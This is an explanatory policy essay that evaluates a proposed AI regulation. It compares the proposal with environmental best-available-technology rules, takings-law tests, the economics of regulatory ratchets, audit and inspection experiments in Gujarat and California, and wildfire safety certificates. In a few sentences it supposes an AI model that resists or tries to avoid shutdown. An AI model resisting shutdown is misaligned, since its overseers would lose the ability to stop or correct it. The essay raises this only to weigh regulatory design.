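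A standard based on the best firm also rises only when somebody notices that the best firm has improved and rewrites the rule. As the Fifth Circuit recounts, the EPA's guidelines for wastewater from steam-electric power plants stayed the same from 1982 to 2015, although more effective and affordable treatment had become widely available. The old guidelines relied on ponds where solids were supposed to sink. Even the 2015 rule kept ponds as the "best available technology" for two kinds of wastewater, until the court struck those parts down.

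The 1982 guidelines were not an isolated case. Reed (1983) found in *New BAT Standards* that the EPA's new "best available" limits for toxic pollutants were often identical to its older limits, for which the law required only "practicable" technology. Where the new limits were stricter, the difference was fairly small. Even when Congress tells an agency to follow the best performer, the agency decides how thoroughly to look for one.

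Planned reviews are also slow. Both sections of the Clean Air Act generally call for one at least every eight years, and the EU aims for an eight-year cycle. A standard for AI needs to be updated much faster, as Oldham's yearly list would have been. But it's doubtful that a new agency could have done every year, for five kinds of harm, what the EPA didn't manage to do in 33 years for one industry's wastewater.

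### Nexus and proportionality

A regulator that can hold every company to the best performer's practice might ask a company to pay for almost anything a competitor pays for. Oldham limited that power with two tests, nexus and proportionality, which the US Supreme Court developed in disputes about building permits.

The Fifth Amendment forbids the government from taking private property for public use without fair compensation. The two tests are meant to stop a city from getting around this rule by refusing a landowner a building permit until they hand over a strip of their land.

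In *Nollan v. California Coastal Commission* (1987), a couple wanted to replace a small beach house with a larger one. The state agreed on condition that they let the public walk along their part of the beach, because the bigger house would block the view of the sea from the road. The Court found no "essential nexus" between the harm and the condition, since people already walking on the beach could see the sea.

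*Dolan v. City of Tigard* (1994) added a proportionality requirement. The owner of a plumbing supply store in Oregon wanted to build a bigger store. The city asked for land along a creek and a strip for a cycle path, partly to offset the extra traffic. A cycle path is related to traffic, so there was a nexus. But the city had shown only that the path could reduce traffic, not that its demand was in "rough proportionality" to the effect of the larger store.

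In *Sheetz v. County of El Dorado* (2024), a California county charged a man a $23,420 traffic fee before he could put a manufactured home on his land. The county took the amount from a schedule set by its elected board, and the state's courts had held that such fees were exempt from the two tests. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the exemption but left open how closely a fee on a whole class of properties must fit each property.

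Oldham had these cases in mind because the Commission, too, would have held up something a company wanted and could have asked for money or services before letting it go ahead. Companies would probably have called that extortion. Oldham anticipated the objection by writing that the measure "does not take private property for public use" and by using the Court's own phrases, "essential nexus" and "roughly proportional". *Sheetz* may have made this precaution look more necessary, since it ruled out the argument that legislation is exempt from the tests. A measure passed by voters would presumably have counted as legislation for this purpose.

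Still, the Constitution probably didn't require the tests here. The permit cases are about land. In *Koontz v. St. Johns River Water Management District* (2013), the Court extended the tests to demands for money, but it relied on the link between the money and a particular piece of land. And in *Eastern Enterprises v. Apfel* (1998), a case about health benefits for retired coal miners, five of the nine justices thought that a law isn't a taking if it merely obliges a company to pay money. Trade secrets are the main exception for AI companies, because the Court recognised them as property in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). On most other matters, Oldham's text offered companies more protection than they could have constitutionally demanded.

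That protection would have weakened the rest of the scheme, because judges would have decided questions of proportionality afresh. Under the initiative, a Sacramento judge could have overruled the Commission's experts on how much protection a risk justified. Courts reviewing pollution and workplace rules, by contrast, usually accept an agency's reasonable reading of disputed evidence. In *Steelworkers*, the D.C. Circuit deferred to OSHA's weighing of conflicting science.

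The tests are also in tension with demonstrated best practices, because they depend on the harm a company itself causes, while best practices depend on what a competitor does. Suppose Birch spends $300 million retraining workers its software has displaced, and Cedar's software has displaced a tenth as many. An order that Cedar spend $300 million would fail the proportionality test, while an order to spend $30 million might pass. The Commission would therefore have had to define the best practice as an amount per displaced worker. European law deals with a similar problem by allowing a weaker limit where a plant's location or technical features would make the usual one disproportionately expensive.

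For catastrophic risks, proportionality depends on a probability that nobody can measure well. Oldham's text ties obligations to the "magnitude and probability" of harm. A one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion in damage means an average loss of $100 million a year, which could justify expensive safeguards. If the company's experts put the chance at one in 100,000, the average loss is $1 million a year. A judge deciding the matter afresh would have had to choose between the two estimates.

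Under one clause, the Commission must reduce a company's obligations proportionately if projected harms "do not materialize". This is sensible for job losses, since a company shouldn't keep paying for layoffs that never happened. But a good safeguard against a catastrophe is supposed to prevent the harm, so the clause could have reduced a company's obligations because its safeguards worked. By the same logic, a town could stop maintaining its dam because it hadn't flooded since the dam was built. A court could avoid that result by asking what would have happened without the safeguard, though the clause doesn't mention this test.

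### Yardsticks, ratchets and rivals

Andrei Shleifer's *A Theory of Yardstick Competition* (1985) makes the best economic case for comparing firms with one another. Shleifer considered a regulator that sets prices for local monopolies, such as water companies, without knowing how cheaply each could operate. If the regulator covers each company's actual costs, no company has a reason to cut them. Shleifer proposed basing each company's price on the average cost of the others.

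Suppose three similar water companies have costs of $10, $12 and $14 per customer, and the regulator sets each company's price at the average cost of the other two. The prices are then $13, $12 and $11. The third company loses $3 per customer and has to improve. If the first company cuts its cost to $9, its price stays at $13 and it keeps the extra dollar. The regulator gets all three to cut costs without learning how they do it.

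This works only if the companies are comparable and don't collude, and if the regulator is willing to let a bad one fail. It also depends on each company's target being independent of its own performance, which is not the case in Oldham's scheme. If a developer invents a better safeguard, it may be added to the list of best practices, and the developer may then have to keep using it to renew its certificate, even if it turns out to be expensive.

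Economists call this the ratchet effect. Workers who are given more work after finishing early learn to slow down. *The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards* (Puller, 2006) gives examples from regulation, including claims that American carmakers delayed work on cleaner engines in the 1970s to hold up emission standards. Section 112 reduces the effect a little. When the EPA calculates the average of the best 12%, it leaves out plants that reached the strictest level of control only shortly before, so a sudden improvement doesn't immediately count against the industry. Oldham's text doesn't include a similar grace period.

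But competition can also lead a company to want a stricter standard, if the standard hurts its rivals more. According to Puller, Whirlpool invested heavily in efficient refrigerators and then lobbied for tougher efficiency rules. DuPont, a leading developer of substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals, planned to phase those chemicals out ahead of schedule. Some analysts thought it hoped to bring regulation forward and hurt competitors that had no good substitute.

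Puller's model puts the two motives together in four steps. The regulator announces a standard, and the firms spend money on research to make compliance cheaper. The regulator then looks at the results and revises the standard, and finally the firms compete for customers. A firm's total profit is

Π = π(own cost, rivals' costs) − R

where π is what it earns in the market and R is its research spending. More research lowers the firm's own cost of compliance, but it also leads the regulator to tighten the standard, which raises that cost again. This is the ratchet. The tighter standard raises rivals' costs too, which helps the firm. Some of the research leaks out and lowers rivals' costs, which hurts it.

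With only one firm, there are no rivals to burden, and the regulator's freedom to revise the standard leaves society worse off. With several firms, each firm's chance to raise its rivals' costs offsets some of that loss. A regulator free to revise its standard can even get more clean technology from an industry than a regulator that has committed to one in advance. This is encouraging for Oldham's design, since the Commission would have revised its list every year.

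The model, however, makes the generous assumptions that the regulator cares only about the public good and knows everyone's costs, and that research always produces a predictable result. Under the initiative, publishing best practices every year would also have weakened the incentive to lead by helping rivals catch up. A company much larger than the others might have had less reason to lead because it had no comparable rival to burden. *The Strategic Use of Innovation to Influence Environmental Policy* (Moner-Colonques and Rubio, 2015) finds that when there is only one firm and each additional unit of pollution does more damage than the last, the firm's strategic behavior benefits society only if the government uses a tax instead of a standard.

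*Lagged Regulation of Energy Industries* (Heyes 1995) uses a simple model to show that an agency can influence the supply of clean technologies by how long it takes to revise a standard. With a yearly list, rivals must quickly adopt the leader's practice, which rewards leading, but the standard also tightens again sooner.

Regulators sometimes hesitate to base a standard on the best performer. Puller mentions that in 1998 the US Department of Energy worried that requiring every manufacturer to match the most efficient refrigerator might raise antitrust problems. A commission that delayed all but one AI developer would have faced the same worry.

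Companies can also agree that nobody will lead. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required, though they had the technology to do it. Daimler escaped a fine because it reported the arrangement. AI has few leading developers, and under the initiative each could have read the others' public plans to check that nobody was getting ahead. As long as nobody did, the Commission couldn't have issued a delay order against any of them.

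### A game with two firms

Suppose there are only two developers, Alder and Birch, of similar size. Neither has a tested way to shut down its most autonomous model, and developing a tested shutdown method would cost $40 million. The first company to do so would earn a certificate. The Commission would then delay its rival's next launch, and the first company would gain extra sales.

If those sales are worth $60 million, Alder gains $20 million by going first, so it does. If they're worth $10 million, Alder loses $30 million by going first. Birch faces the same figures, so neither company goes first. Then no best practice exists in this category, nobody can earn a certificate, and the Commission has no basis for a delay order. The shutdown procedure might have prevented $500 million of damage to other people, but neither company counts that damage in its decision.

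The gap between $60 million and $10 million could come simply from how easily the rival, Birch, can copy the leader's procedure. Suppose each month of delay is worth $10 million to the leader, so the full 180 days is worth about $60 million. Birch would have learned what to fix from the delay order. If it can copy the procedure almost at once and the Commission takes 30 days to approve it, the delay lasts a month and is worth $10 million. The scheme therefore rewards companies most for safeguards that rivals struggle to copy, even though the public would benefit most from safeguards that spread quickly.

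Uncertainty also makes leading less attractive. Even with $60 million at stake, Alder must believe the chance of a full delay order is above two in three, because two-thirds of $60 million is $40 million. Oldham's text required four findings for such an order and allowed quick court review, so a cautious company might well have expected a lower chance.

The first case becomes more complicated when both companies choose at the same time. Assume a delay costs the rival as much as it earns the leader.

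| Choice | Alder's result | Birch's result |
|---|---|---|
| Only Alder adopts | +$20 million | −$60 million |
| Only Birch adopts | −$60 million | +$20 million |
| Both adopt | −$40 million | −$40 million |
| Neither adopts | $0 | $0 |

Alder is better off adopting whether or not Birch does, and the same is true for Birch. Both therefore adopt, which is what the public wants. But each ends up $40 million poorer than if neither had adopted. The situation where the scheme's incentives are strongest therefore also gives both a strong motive to collude by agreeing in advance not to adopt.

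Real companies have other reasons to adopt safeguards, including lawsuits, customers and their own engineers' opinions, so a best practice might appear even where none appears in the game. The initiative would then deserve little credit. A regulator that wanted to help pioneers directly could pay them. In the second case, a payment of more than $30 million would persuade Alder to go first.

Section 111 also helps pioneers by letting the EPA waive the normal limits for a new plant that tries a promising but unproven system. The waiver lasts at most seven years, and the EPA can grant only as many as it needs to find out whether the system works. Section 111 rules out waivers that would create an unreasonable risk to public health or safety. A similar waiver for AI would likewise be safe only if failure of the new method did limited damage.

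### When the best firm is still unsafe

The main objection to a relative standard is that the Commission could apply it correctly and still certify an industry in which every developer is dangerous. Suppose, using invented figures, that the most careful of five developers has a 1% chance each year of causing a catastrophe. The other four copy its safeguards perfectly, and all five get certificates. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe is then about 5% a year, or about 40% over ten years if nothing improves.

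Courts have long faced this problem. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, two tugboats lost their barges in a storm they might have avoided if they had carried working radios and heard the forecast. Most tugs carried none. Oldham's scheme would have certified the two tugs, but Judge Learned Hand held their owners responsible because a whole trade "may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices.

One argument for basing standards on the best performers is that regulators may never manage to set an absolute standard. Before 1990, the Clean Air Act told the EPA to set limits on hazardous pollutants that would protect health with an "ample margin of safety". The agency set such limits for only seven substances in two decades, according to Wichers, Cooke and colleagues (1992) in *Regulation of Hazardous Air Pollutants Under the New Clean Air Act*. Congress then listed more than a hundred pollutants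 and told the EPA to start from what the best plants were achieving. Water law changed in a similar way in 1972. Regulators had found it very difficult to work out each factory's duties from the quality of the river beside it, and limits based on technology removed the need to do so.

A relative standard is also feasible by definition, since somebody already meets it, and it should be easier to prove. This is an advantage over a standard based on acceptable risk, which a Commission could spend its first ten years arguing about. The advantage is smaller for AI than for pollution. A monitor on a chimney shows whether a filter works, but proof that a company runs a shutdown drill every month doesn't show that the drill would stop a model that was trying to avoid being shut down. The game also suggests that a relative standard rewards leaders only when the reward is larger than the cost.

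American and European laws combine the two kinds of standard, using a relative one to get every firm to act early and an absolute one to deal with the danger that remains. Under Section 112, the EPA first sets limits based on the best plants, and within eight years it must consider whether the remaining risk is too high. For pollutants that may cause cancer, a lifetime risk of one in a million or more to the most exposed person triggers a second standard. The Clean Water Act adds stricter limits where the technology-based ones would leave a river too dirty, and EU permits work in a similar way.

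Oldham's text includes the first half of that design but only fragments of the second. Emergency orders are available only once a danger is close. The power to require advance approval of high-risk expansions might have supplied the rest, but the text sets no level of risk at which the Commission should refuse approval. The objection is therefore strong against this initiative but much weaker against relative standards in general.

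A legislature could add fixed minimum requirements to a best-performer standard for AI without anyone calculating the probability of an AI catastrophe. In 1990 Congress wrote some minimum requirements for coke ovens, which turn coal into fuel for steelmaking, into section 112 of the Clean Air Act. At most 8% of an oven battery's doors and 1% of its lids may leak, and visible smoke may last no longer than 16 seconds each time workers load an oven. An inspector can check these limits by looking. A similar requirement for AI could limit how long a developer may take to shut down a system running on its own computers, and it would apply even if no developer had yet met it.

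## Controlled studies of mandatory plans, audits and accreditation

Most of what an AI developer would promise in a protection plan happens inside the company, so a regulator would have to rely on documents, auditors and occasional visits. Researchers have tested those tools in other industries by comparing plants, workplaces or hospitals under one form of oversight with similar ones under another.

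### Making firms plan

Management-based regulation, a term from Coglianese and Lazer's *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), requires a firm to study its own hazards, write a plan for controlling them and, usually, follow the plan. A regulator can instead tell a factory which filter to fit on its chimney, or limit the dust that comes out and let the factory work out how to comply.

Coglianese and Lazer argue that this approach is most useful when the regulator can't easily measure results, and when firms differ too much or change too fast for one method to suit them all. In meat plants, for example, inspectors used to look at and smell carcasses, which doesn't detect bacteria, and laboratory results can arrive after the meat has left the plant. Since the late 1990s, American plants have had to work out for themselves where contamination could happen, set limits at those points and keep records.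 Frontier AI fits both conditions well, because its worst failures are too rare to count and its methods change every year.

The same conditions make it hard to tell a good plan from a bad one. The US Department of Agriculture had inspectors in every meat plant, but they could check only whether a plant was following its plan, not whether the plan made sense. When the department reviewed 47 plants in depth in 2000–01, it found significant violations in 44. Of those, 42 had incomplete analyses of their hazards. Officials in the two largest inspection offices thought they might need five more years to review all the plans in their areas. An AI commission would have only a handful of plans to read, so a lack of expertise would be a bigger problem than a backlog.

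A duty to act on a plan can also discourage a firm from looking for problems. In an example from Coglianese and Lazer, a firm's study of its own hazards has a 10% chance of finding a change that would earn it $1 million, so the study brings in $100,000 on average. If the study also has a 10% chance of finding a problem that the regulator will make the firm spend $2 million to fix, the firm loses $100,000 on average and would do better financially by not doing the study.

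Oldham's text made planning compulsory, which helps, but a company could still have decided how hard to look for dangers. The plan would have been binding and mostly public, so a developer would have had a good reason to keep it vague if it suspected a danger that was expensive to address.

The initiative was also only partly management-based. The plan let each developer choose its own methods, but the certificate required it to match what another developer had already done, which is closer to requiring every factory to install the same filter. Studies of planning laws therefore provide evidence about the plans, but little about certifying developers by comparing them with one another.

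Coglianese and Lazer caution that impressive early results from planning rules don't rule out other causes. Salmonella in American meat and poultry fell by between 10% and 60%, depending on the product, after new rules took effect. Damage claims in the chemical industry fell by 40% between 1987 and 1997, and many people credited federal rules that made firms plan for accidents, but the first of those rules dates from 1992, halfway through that period.

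### Toxic chemicals in fourteen states

Massachusetts passed one of the best-known planning laws in 1989. According to *Management-Based Strategies* (Coglianese and Nash, 2006), it grew out of public alarm over a cluster of childhood leukaemia cases in Woburn. Environmental groups seemed likely to win a ban on many toxic chemicals, so industry negotiated a milder law. Firms had to trace how toxic chemicals moved through their plants and write a plan for using less of them. A state-authorised planner had to certify that each plan met the law's criteria, but the firm didn't have to carry out the plan.

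In a survey that Coglianese and Lazer cite, about 80% of facilities still reported putting at least some of their ideas into practice. That makes sense if planning uncovers avoidable costs that nobody had looked for, such as solvent that a plant was buying and then throwing away. The state reported that toxic emissions fell by 87% between 1990 and 1999, but many other New England states also did better than the national average, including states without a comparable law.

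Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, addressed this problem with a much larger comparison. Fourteen states adopted planning laws for toxic chemicals in the 1990s and the rest did not. Bennear followed just over 31,000 manufacturing plants across the country. Plants under the laws cut the total weight of toxic chemicals they released by more than other plants did, and were more likely to change their production to create less waste.

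This is the most relevant evidence for the planning half of Oldham's scheme, because it covers ordinary firms that had to write plans and includes a comparison group. It also suggests that a plan can change what a firm does even when the regulator sets no target.

However, the planning laws weren't assigned to states at random. A state that passes one may have more active environmental groups, stricter inspectors or industries that were about to get cleaner anyway. Following the same plants over time controls for differences that stay constant, but not for those that appear around the same time as the law.

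The data are a bigger concern when applying these findings to AI. They come from the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal register to which plants report their own releases. A planning law might make a plant pollute less, or it might only change what the plant reports. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* points out that better monitoring by regulators can raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether the regulators can verify the reports. A plant that had been understating its pollution might start reporting accurately and appear to get dirtier.

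The total weight of chemicals is also a crude measure of harm, since a pound of a mild irritant counts as much as a pound of a deadly chemical. A plant could score well by cutting the chemical with the largest total weight instead of the most dangerous one. An AI developer could similarly score well by fixing many minor problems and leaving the most serious one.

Planning may also bring most of its benefits early. A plant writing its first plan finds the leaking valve and the wasted solvent, but by its fifth it may find very little. AI developers would have new hazards to look for with each model, so their plans should keep turning up problems for longer. The more likely failure is that a busy team refiles last year's plan with new dates.

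### Who pays the auditor

A regulator that can't trust firms' self-reports can require an outside auditor, but then it has to watch the auditor too. An auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to please the client, and when the regulator learns of a violation, it must ask whether the auditor should have caught it.

The best test of this problem took place in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, Gujarat's plants with a high potential to pollute have had to submit a yearly audit. Each plant chooses and pays an auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the plant's air and water, and reports to the state's pollution board.

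Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the board to change this arrangement for some plants. They studied all 473 eligible plants, mostly textile factories, around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They randomly assigned 233 plants to a new system for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old one.

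| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid the auditor | The plant | A central fund |
| Fee for a year's audit | About $480 on average | $900, fixed in advance |
| Re-checks | A sample late in the second year, for research only | 20% of readings, unannounced |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, fees from $700 to $1,050 |

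Engineering colleges did the re-checks, measuring the same pollutants at the same spot, typically within two weeks of the auditor's visit. This let the researchers compare the auditor's report with the plant's actual emissions.

Under the old system, auditors' reports often had little to do with plants' actual emissions. Auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in boiler smoke, but re-checks found that only 41% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit, where they would attract the least attention, compared with 19% of the re-checks. Low audit fees help to explain the discrepancy. A proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about $800, so an auditor charging $480 probably wasn't taking all the samples.

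Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely passed about 29% of readings. The new system cut that by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new system. The improvement therefore didn't come simply from finding more honest auditors.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary from plant to plant.) Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution. The estimated change in air pollution was small enough to be due to chance.

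The share of readings within the legal limits, however, barely changed. Honest audits led to improvement at the dirtiest plants but made little difference at moderate offenders, probably because the pollution board rarely threatened severe penalties for small violations. When its inspectors found a plant slightly over a limit, the board threatened to close it or cut off its electricity less than 10% of the time, compared with over 70% for plants at more than ten times the limit.

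The pollution result is less secure than the result on honesty. A good part of it comes from a few very dirty plants under the old system, and when Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the estimated effect fell by nearly half. They had reasons to think the extreme readings were real, including those plants' long records of violations. They also introduced random assignment, the higher fee and the re-checks together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy in the second year, which suggests that the money itself mattered, but the researchers hadn't randomised that change.

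Two years is also a short time. An engineering college that re-checks the same auditors for a decade might become friendly with them.

Gujarat's old audit system already had many of the safeguards that people propose for AI audits. Auditors needed relevant degrees and had to renew their certification every two years. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the board could strike off an auditor who filed false reports. Auditors still invented numbers, because the plants chose and paid them. Oldham's text has its own rules on evaluators' independence, but the failures in Gujarat suggest that the most important test of such rules is whether a developer can replace an evaluator it doesn't like.

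A tentative estimate puts the new system's extra cost at about $1,300 per plant, including pollution equipment, against benefits of about $7,300 from cleaner air and water. Yet Duflo and colleagues knew of no market where someone other than the audited firm hired the auditor.

### Sending more inspectors

A regulator could also inspect plants more often itself instead of using auditors. The same researchers tested this in Gujarat at the same time. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018), they doubled the inspection rate at a randomly chosen group of plants and had the board assign the extra visits at random, so that inspectors couldn't choose where to make them.

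Compliance rose only slightly. In a 2014 working paper on the experiment, Duflo and colleagues reported that plants in the programme were more than twice as likely as others to be inspected and cited for breaking pollution rules. But the board was no more likely to catch extreme polluters, the ones it punished severely. An agency that judged the programme by counting inspections and citations would have thought it more successful than it was.

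The explanation seems to be that the board already had a fair idea of which plants polluted most. When it chose its own inspections, it visited half the plants less than once a year and might visit those it expected to be dirtiest ten times. Using a model fitted to the experiment, Duflo and colleagues estimated that inspections chosen by the board reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. This estimate comes from a simulation, so it depends on the model correctly describing how plants respond to the threat of a fine. The board's information was still poor, and according to the model, better monitoring would have reduced pollution further.

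Random inspections had better results in California. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, compared 409 workplaces in dangerous industries that the state's safety agency, Cal/OSHA, had picked at random for inspection with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but not picked. Injury rates fell 9.4% more at the inspected workplaces, and injury costs fell 26% more. The researchers found no sign that inspected firms lost jobs or sales or were more likely to close, although a study of this size could miss a small effect.

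Differences between the two settings help reconcile the results. In Gujarat, the random visits were added to a system that already concentrated on the worst plants, and for many of the others a citation was cheaper than new equipment. In California, a random visit was often the only one a workplace had in years, and fixing an unguarded machine may cost very little. Random inspection probably works best when the regulator doesn't know where the problems are and firms can fix them cheaply.

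A new AI commission would have no inspection history to learn from, so it might start with random checks and move towards targeted ones as it learned which systems caused trouble. It is much less clear that AI safety problems are cheap to fix. A missing access control may be, but a model that resists shutdown probably isn't.

### Accredited hospitals

Hospital accreditation is closer to the certificate in Oldham's scheme, because an outside body decides whether a whole organisation is good enough. American hospitals that want payment from Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, can either get accreditation from a private organisation or have a state agency review them. Most choose a private accreditor, which charges them a fee.

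*Association Between Patient Outcomes and Accreditation in US Hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, 2018) compared about 3,300 accredited hospitals with about 1,100 that relied on state reviews. It used records of more than four million patients aged 65 and over.

Among patients with common medical conditions, 10.2% died within 30 days at accredited hospitals and 10.6% at state-reviewed hospitals. That difference of four deaths per 1,000 patients would be a worthwhile benefit if accreditation caused it, but it didn't meet the strict threshold for statistical significance that the researchers had set in advance. Death rates after surgery were the same, at 2.4%. Accredited hospitals readmitted slightly fewer medical patients (22.4% against 23.2%), but patients rated state-reviewed hospitals slightly higher. Hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission, by far the largest accreditor, did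 no better than those accredited by its competitors.

The study was observational. Hospitals chose their own form of review, and those that chose accreditation tended to be larger and more urban. The researchers adjusted for differences among patients and hospitals, but they could not account for any that were missing from the records.

Every hospital in the study had to pass some sort of inspection, so the study compares private reviewers with government reviewers and can't show that accreditation is useless. The results do undermine the assumption that a more prestigious certificate identifies a safer organisation. If that assumption fails for hospitals, where reviewers have decades of experience and millions of patient records, a certificate for AI developers deserves some scepticism in its first few years.

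### Five developers instead of 473 plants

The most obvious obstacle to applying these results to AI is the small number of firms. Suppose there are five frontier developers, and a state picks two at random for a new kind of audit. There are ten ways to pick two firms out of five, so even if the audit had no effect, those two would turn out to be the safest one time in ten. Researchers usually want the odds of a fluke to be one in 20 or less, and no result from this trial could meet that standard.

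Protection plans are harder to evaluate when the harms they target are rare. A California workplace study can count thousands of injuries, and a hospital study can count deaths, but a study of AI catastrophes might have none to count. If each of the five developers has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, as in the earlier invented example, the chance of ten years without one is about 61%. Even if protection plans halved the risk, that chance would rise only to about 78%. A decade without a catastrophe is therefore likely whether or not the plans work, so it would not prove that they do.

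AI also lacks a good equivalent of the re-check. The engineering colleges in Gujarat could put a probe in the same pipe and measure the same chemical in the same units, but nobody has a comparable way to measure the risk of loss of control or concentration of power. Parts of a protection plan could still be re-checked. An evaluator could repeat a developer's test on the same version of the model, try to get past a security control, or arrive unannounced and ask to see a shutdown drill.

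Advance notice can distort an audit's results. Auditors in Gujarat arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could run its pollution equipment for the day and switch it off afterwards. The re-checks were unannounced. A developer that knows the date and content of a test could similarly tighten a safeguard against the specific attacks the evaluator will try.

None of these studies tested a relative standard, either. The Gujarat limit for particles was fixed at 150 milligrams per cubic metre of smoke, regardless of how clean the cleanest plant was. The plants in Bennear's study had no target. The results therefore can't show how strong the ratchet effect would be under a scheme like Oldham's.

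The evidence about incentives does carry over. Auditors in Gujarat lied because it made them money, and most of them stopped when it no longer did, which has nothing to do with textiles. An evaluator whose income comes from a few AI developers has, if anything, more to lose by annoying one of them than an auditor with 400 potential clients. Duflo and colleagues note that firms in a concentrated audit market may have more of a reputation to protect, but they don't find this reassuring, given how the big American auditors and credit-rating agencies have performed.

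The link between honest reports and penalties should also hold for AI developers. The new audits reduced pollution because the board was already punishing plants. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity to about one plant in ten. Under Oldham's text, losing a certificate over a poor but truthful audit would have done a developer little harm unless a delay order followed. If developers behaved like Gujarat's moderate polluters, one in that position would have accepted the bad report and carried on as before.

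With only five developers, a regulator can study each plan before approving it, which Coglianese and Lazer consider too expensive when there are thousands of sites. It could also collect audit fees from all five and pay evaluators itself, as the researchers did in Gujarat. Assigning evaluators at random would be harder. Few organisations can evaluate a frontier model, and each needs time to learn how a developer's systems work, so randomly reassigning them every year would waste much of what they had learned. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for complicated clients. Three years might be reasonable for AI, provided that the developer has no say in what happens when the assignment ends.

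Because there are so few firms, a commission could also randomise over claims. Suppose the five developers' plans contain 200 specific claims in total, such as that a filter blocked 95% of a certain kind of attack, or that engineers tested a shutdown procedure in March. The commission could re-check 40 of them at random, the same proportion as in Gujarat. If 12 were false, it could estimate that roughly 30% of all the claims were false. This would measure honesty, not safety, but a regulator that certifies companies based on their plans needs to know how much of what it reads is true. The commission could also give half the claims to evaluators the developers chose and half to evaluators it chose itself, and compare how often each group reported a problem.

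## California's wildfire plans and annual safety certificates

California already has a scheme with much the same parts as Oldham's. Since 2019, its large private power companies have had to file plans to keep their equipment from starting fires, and a state agency reviews the plans and issues certificates that last a year. The scheme has since gone through a harsh audit, a disaster and a round of amendments, so there is a record of how its plans and certificates worked in practice. Without a comparison group, that record can't show how many fires the scheme prevented.

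Electrical equipment caused about 10% of the wildfires that the state's fire service handled from 2016 to 2020, but those fires accounted for 19% of the area burned, according to the California State Auditor's *Electrical System Safety* (2022). The high winds that blow branches onto power lines also spread the flames.

In 2019 lawmakers passed Assembly Bill 1054, which set up a Wildfire Fund to help utilities pay claims after a fire. The fund's three members are Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), Southern California Edison (Edison) and San Diego Gas & Electric. Its money comes from the utilities, a charge on customers' bills and a state loan, and it was meant to be able to pay about $21 billion in claims. Under the same bill, a utility that earned a safety certificate by taking certain safety steps would get better terms from the fund.

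The Office of Energy Infrastructure Safety issues the certificates. It began as a division of the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which sets electricity prices, and became a separate body in July 2021. Six months later it had 30 employees, while the six utilities it oversees had more than 47,000 in 2020.

### Seven conditions

Under the current law, which FindLaw reproduces as it stood in January 2026, a utility must document seven things:

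- an approved wildfire mitigation plan
- its agreement to carry out the recommendations of its latest safety culture assessments, which look at how seriously people in the company take safety
- a safety committee on its board, with members who have relevant experience
- executive bonuses that depend on measurable safety targets and have the office's approval
- board-level reporting on safety to the office and the CPUC
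- new executive contracts with strict limits on guaranteed cash and a large share of long-term pay
- current work on the measures in its plan, with progress reports every quarter

Only the first and last deal directly with fire prevention. The other five concern how the company governs itself and pays its executives. None sets an acceptable level of fire risk or compares one utility with another. The office must issue a certificate to any utility that produces the documents.

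The office explains in its *Certificate (Formerly Safety Certification) FAQ* that a certificate does not guarantee that a utility has taken every possible step to prevent fires, or even that it is fully complying with its own plan. The law also provides no way to revoke a certificate.

California's renewal process works better than the one in Oldham's text, which left a company exposed if the regulator was slow. The wildfire office has 90 days to decide on an application and can extend that period for good cause, but the old certificate remains valid until it decides.

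### What a certificate is worth

When a utility's equipment starts a fire, the victims can sue the utility. If a year's claims exceed $1 billion or the insurance the utility must carry, whichever is greater, the California Wildfire Fund can pay the rest. The CPUC then decides whether the utility acted prudently. According to the fund's *Participating Utility Companies*, the utility must repay the fund only if it acted imprudently, and then in proportion to its fault.

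A certificate helps the utility at both stages. The CPUC presumes that a utility with a certificate acted reasonably, whereas a utility without one has to prove it. A certified utility has to prove it only if somebody raises "serious doubt", according to the January 2025 version of the law on FindLaw.

The certificate also limits how much the utility repays if it loses. The cap is 20% of its "transmission and distribution equity rate base", roughly what shareholders have invested in its power lines, minus other recent repayments. The statute, reproduced in Legalfina's *Section § 3291*, removes the cap if the utility had no valid certificate on the day the fire started, or if the fund's administrator finds that the utility consciously or wilfully disregarded other people's rights and safety.

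Suppose shareholders have $20 billion invested in a utility's lines, and a fire costs the fund $10 billion. If the CPUC finds the whole amount unreasonable, the utility repays $4 billion with a certificate and $10 billion without one, so the certificate saves it $6 billion. The certificate could save it the full $10 billion if the utility would otherwise have failed to prove its case and nobody raises serious doubt about the utility.

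The certificate mainly determines how much of the bill shareholders pay and how much stays with the fund, which customers help finance. None of this affects the victims' lawsuits.

A reward this large gives every utility a strong reason to get a certificate, but it also makes one hard to withhold. If the office refused a certificate over a moderate failing, a fire the next day might cost the company billions of dollars more, and lenders would know that. Oldham's certificate offered only a shorter notice period and protection from delay orders. That would have been a weaker incentive, but the Commission could have refused a certificate without threatening a company's survival.

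### Certificates for flawed plans

In 2020 the office found at least one "Class A" deficiency, the most serious kind, in each of the three largest utilities' plans. None of the utilities had shown how its fire-risk models affected its decisions, so none could show that it was working on its most dangerous lines first.

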